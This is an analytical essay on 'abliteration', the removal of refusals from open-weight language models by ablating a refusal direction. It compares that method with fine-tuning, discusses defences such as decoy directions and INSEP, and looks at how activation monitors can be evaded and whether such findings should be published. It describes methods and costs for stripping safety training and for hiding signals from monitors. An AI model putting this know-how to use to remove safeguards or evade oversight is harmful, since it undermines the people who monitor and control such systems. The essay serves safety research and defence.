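Truong argues that most defences against abliteration overlook its cause, which is how easily an attacker can extract the refusal direction. This raises a more general worry that attackers can find and remove any safety mechanism that researchers can find and describe. But people were removing refusals by fine-tuning before anyone published the ablation method, and fine-tuning doesn't require knowing where the refusal mechanism is. So the danger of an easily located mechanism depends on how much it adds to the methods attackers already had.

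### Three meanings of "legible"

Refusal can be legible in three senses. It may be compact, so that changing a small part of the model removes it. Its signal may be linearly readable, so that a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation shows whether a request is harmful. Or people may understand the mechanism and have published a description of it.

The refusal direction has all three properties, but a mechanism can have one without the others. A readable signal need not control refusal. In Zou and colleagues' suffix experiment, Vicuna complied even though its harmfulness signal stayed readable. A compact mechanism could go unnoticed for years. Researchers could publish a full account of a mechanism that involves most of the network without giving anyone a simple way to remove it.

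### Does a compact mechanism help the attacker?

Removing a compact safety mechanism takes only a small edit, which should leave the rest of the model intact. The 2024 results support this, since a rank-one edit barely changed most test scores. But compactness helps an attacker only if other methods remove fewer refusals or damage the model more.

Arditi and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning on Llama 3 8B. To get harmful training examples, they had Mistral 7B, which seldom refuses, write five answers to each harmful instruction. For each instruction, they kept one answer that contained no refusal phrase and that a classifier labelled unsafe, if there was one. This left 243 examples, and training took about ten minutes on one data-centre GPU.

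| Version of Llama 3 8B | Refused | Answers classed as safe | Loss on original model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95% | 97% | 0.195 |
| Directional ablation | 1% | 15% | 0.213 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 8% | 0.273 |

The last column shows how unlikely each version was to produce the original model's answers to harmless instructions, so a lower number means a smaller change. Ablation changed the model less, but fine-tuning left slightly fewer safe answers.

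Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, reported a similar result for Llama 3 70B, using weights that Arditi's group had edited. Attack success rates across HarmBench categories, excluding copyright violations, were 6–40% for the original model, 91–100% after fine-tuning and 80–100% after ablation. On a shortened version of the arithmetic test GSM8K, the original model scored 91.6%, the fine-tuned one 87.0% and the ablated one 92.5%. Ablation may therefore leave an attacker with a slightly more capable model than fine-tuning does, but removal doesn't depend on the mechanism being compact.

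Spreading refusal over many layers gives little protection if every layer uses the same direction. Muhamed and colleagues call refusal localised if ablating any single layer in the zone that produces it destroys nearly all of it, and distributed if many layers contribute, so that ablating any one only partly reduces it. They mention Llama 2 and Yi as models with distributed or sparse patterns. Arditi's group could still remove most refusals from both families, because their edit removes the direction from every layer at once.

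### Does a readable signal help?

If a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts separate clearly along one direction, an attacker can find that direction by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's, then ablate it. This attack assumes that the direction that best distinguishes harmful requests also controls refusal. Brugere and colleagues tested that assumption on Llama 3.2 1B, using a direction that separates the two groups better than the difference in means does.

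The difference in means, $\mu_U - \mu_S$, ignores how much prompts vary within each group. The alternative corrects for this variation:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_U - \mu_S).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the activations vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Suppose the activations have two entries, the group means differ by (4, 3), and the entries vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. Along the difference in means, the group means are 5 apart and the standard deviation is about 8, so the groups overlap heavily. Dividing each entry of the difference by its variance gives $w$ = (4/100, 3/0.25) = (0.04, 12), which points almost entirely along the second entry. In that direction the means are about 3 apart and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the groups hardly overlap.

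In the undefended model, the corrected direction separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly (AUC 1.000, compared with 0.997 for the difference in means). But ablating the corrected direction raised the harm score only from 0.08 to 0.40, while ablating the difference in means raised it to 0.54. The corrected direction also separated the prompts at the model's first layer, before any processing related to refusal. Brugere and colleagues conclude that it tracks a prompt's content rather than the decision to refuse.

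An attacker also doesn't have to read the signal. The optimisation-based edit that Young tested makes the model treat harmful prompts more like harmless ones without estimating a direction. A model that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones has to process them differently somewhere, so a developer can't eliminate that difference without eliminating refusal. Young points out that defences built around the attacker's estimate of a direction may become less useful if attackers stop estimating one.

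A readable signal still helps attackers who use averages to estimate the refusal direction. INSEP and decoy directions both made such attacks much less successful by corrupting that estimate. Truong's diagnosis therefore applies to these attacks, but not to the removal of refusals in general.

### Cost, skill and the final result

Fine-tuning could already remove safety training with little compute before the refusal direction became widely known. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid the safety training of Llama 2 chat models on one GPU. They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their 70B model refused about 1% of prompts on two refusal benchmarks and kept its scores on two tests of general performance. Arditi and colleagues report that two other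 groups, Yang and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues, also removed safety training by fine-tuning in 2023, with minimal loss of ability.

| Study | Method | Largest model | Stated cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, October 2023 | Fine-tuning | Llama 2 70B | Under $200 |
| Arditi and colleagues, June 2024 | Directional ablation | 70 billion parameters | Under $5 |
| Volkov, July 2024 | Fine-tuning | Llama 3 70B | Under $2.50 |

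The difference between $5 and $2.50 means little, because both are rough upper limits and neither includes the work of preparing data. In 2024 ablation was much cheaper than fine-tuning had been in 2023, but within weeks Volkov had shown that fine-tuning could cost just as little. He estimates that removing safety training from a model of a given ability took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, though the 2022 figure is extrapolated from a smaller model. Part of the fall came from small models becoming more capable, since Llama 3 8B scored about as well on MMLU as the original 65B Llama. None of these reductions required knowledge of the refusal direction, so publishing it probably had little lasting effect on cost.

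Ablation had a larger effect on the skill needed to strip a model. Fine-tuning needs examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues say collecting good ones takes considerable effort. Volkov used two private collections, one of about 5,000 questions with answers and another of about 18,000. Ablation needs no training, only harmful and harmless requests, which public benchmarks supply, so it was easy to automate. Muhamed and colleagues say automated removal now requires no expertise in machine learning, and they consider it the main way people tamper with open-weight models. The increase in uncensored models after a free tool appeared is consistent with this.

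But the optimisation-based edit is also automated, and it doesn't rely on the refusal direction or require its users to understand how refusal works. People who only wanted an uncensored model never needed much skill, because they could download one. Volkov notes that someone who has fine-tuned a model can share the result as an add-on of less than 100 MB, which anyone can attach to their own copy. The published mechanism mainly increased the number of people who could strip a new model themselves.

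Ablation may also have shortened the time between a model's release and the arrival of a version without refusals. According to Volkov, a high-quality version of this kind took 20 days to appear for Llama 3 70B, and the one he cites was abliterated. Heretic's developer claims to have abliterated Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Whether a model's safety training can be removed has depended much less on how easily its refusal mechanism can be located. In the side-by-side tests on Llama 3.2 1B, a short run of harmful fine-tuning undid even the defences that had withstood weight edits. An easily located mechanism would matter more if developers found a way to block fine-tuning. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, for example, a simple weight edit worked against TAR much more often than fine-tuning did. Blocking fine-tuning therefore gains a developer little unless the defence also withstands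 ablation.

### What defenders gain from the same knowledge

A company that runs a model can use a direction to detect harmful requests. It can measure each token's position along the direction with one dot product and block or review a request if the value is too high. But a monitor that checked only the refusal direction at the last token would have missed the adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied, because the suffix suppressed the direction there.

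Knowing where the safety mechanism is helps defenders most with hosted models, because someone who runs downloaded weights can leave the monitor out. The same knowledge helps attackers most with open-weight models, because ablation requires the weights.

Developers can also use ablation to correct false refusals. Brugere and colleagues cite work by Xinpeng Wang and colleagues (2025), who reduce false refusals by ablating a single vector. The difficulty is to leave justified refusals in place. In Gemma 2 9B, Joad and colleagues found that ablating one safety direction removed most refusals of both kinds. However, their direction for over-refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.63 to the one for general safety. If both vectors have length one, the part of the over-refusal direction perpendicular to the safety direction has length

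$$\sqrt{1 - 0.63^2} \approx 0.78.$$

A developer could try ablating only that part, which would leave the activation's position along the safety direction unchanged at the point of the edit. The edit might still weaken justified refusals through its effect on later layers, so the developer would have to test both justified and unjustified refusals.

Knowing what attackers remove also helps developers train models to resist the attack. ReFAT and DeepRefusal both simulate the loss of the refusal direction during training, which requires an estimate of that direction. To use decoy directions, developers also need to know which layers produce refusal. In models with localised refusal, putting decoys among those layers can disrupt refusal and make the model easier to attack.

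In return, Muhamed and colleagues report that optimising the decoys takes 30 to 450 times less compute per configuration than the trained defences they compared. When the attacker repeatedly estimated new directions on Llama 3 8B, the worst-case attack success rate was 65% with decoys and 58% with the best trained defence. Neither protects the model well, but a developer has to know something about the refusal direction to build the decoys.

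### Hiding the signal from monitors

A defence that hides the signal from attackers may also hide it from monitors that read the same activations. Brugere and colleagues cite *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, by Luke Bailey and colleagues (2026), which found that a model's activations can change enough to evade such monitors while its behaviour stays the same. Bailey and colleagues treat this as a weakness of monitoring, but INSEP trains for a similar property.

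Brugere and colleagues applied several detectors to Llama 3.2 1B before and after training to find out what INSEP hides. The table gives each detector's AUC, and the last column shows the range over three training runs.

| Detector | Original model | With INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1.000 | 0.533–0.594 |
| Corrected linear direction | 1.000 | 0.997–1.000 |
| Classifier with a curved boundary | 1.000 | 0.949–0.965 |
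| Length of the activation | 0.506 | 0.508–0.541 |

INSEP made the simplest useful monitor almost worthless, but barely affected the one that corrects for variation within each group. After six times as much training, the second monitor still had an AUC of 0.996, although the distance between the groups, relative to their spread, had fallen from 18.6 to 2.7. On this evidence, a company that used INSEP could keep monitoring activations by fitting a better monitor to the defended model.

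The test was easier than real monitoring, though. The harmful prompts came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions on mostly unrelated topics, so a classifier could do well by recognising the topic alone. The corrected direction's success at the first layer of the undefended model makes this a serious possibility. A real monitor also has to distinguish a dangerous question about chemicals from an ordinary one. INSEP might suppress the information needed for such difficult cases, and these tests would not reveal it.

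Decoy directions should create less of a conflict, because they increase the difference between harmful and harmless prompts instead of reducing it. A monitor could measure the decoy itself. But the decoy's size depends on the activation's position along the refusal direction, so a jailbreak that lowers that position would also shrink the decoy.

The original developer could instead run the monitor on a private, undefended copy of the model. This takes more computing but avoids the conflict. A company that hosts someone else's defended model wouldn't normally have that copy.

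### Should researchers publish such findings?

Arditi and colleagues published their method with code and defended the decision in the paper. They wrote that people could already strip open-weight models by fine-tuning, so the new method only "marginally lowers the bar" and does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights. They thought the risk of misuse from the models of the time was relatively low but could soon become significant, and that policymakers and researchers needed a scientific consensus on the limits of safety training before then.

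Their claim about the bar is well supported on cost but less so on skill. More people can use a simple method than a complicated one with the same result, and the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face grew about tenfold between 2024 and 2026. Nobody can withdraw a published method, and refined versions of this one still work on much more capable models. An opponent of publication could reasonably argue that the group, which expected the risk to grow, should have given more weight to future models.

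If Arditi's group had kept the finding private, someone else would probably have found the method soon, though perhaps without describing it as clearly. Panickssery had published closely related work in 2023, as had Zou and colleagues. Once Arditi's group had a procedure, generating and selecting a direction took about five minutes for models with up to 14 billion parameters and about an hour for larger ones.

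The group could have warned developers before publishing, as security researchers often do with software flaws so that the company has time to send users a fix. But a model developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a private warning could have protected only future models. It would also have reached fewer of the outside researchers who have since proposed defences.

Researchers can also publish a result without everything needed to repeat it. Volkov reported the cost of fine-tuning but did not release his training examples. Brugere and colleagues acknowledged that their benchmark could help an attacker choose a poorly defended model, but decided that withholding it would leave people relying on defences that don't work. They did not release the defended or attacked models. Young released all his edited models except the five versions of Gemma 2 27B. Publishing edited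 models makes the results easier to check, but unlike describing the mechanism, it also gives people models that are ready to use.

Keeping the mechanism secret would in any case be weak protection. Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Muhamed and colleagues follow this rule by assuming the attacker knows about the decoys.

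Users of an open-weight model have no secret key to keep from an attacker, because anyone who downloads the model gets all its weights. For the decoys, the closest equivalent to a key is the original weights, which the developer must never release. Unlike a stolen key, which can be replaced, a leak of the original weights can't be fixed, because the developer can't take the undefended model back.
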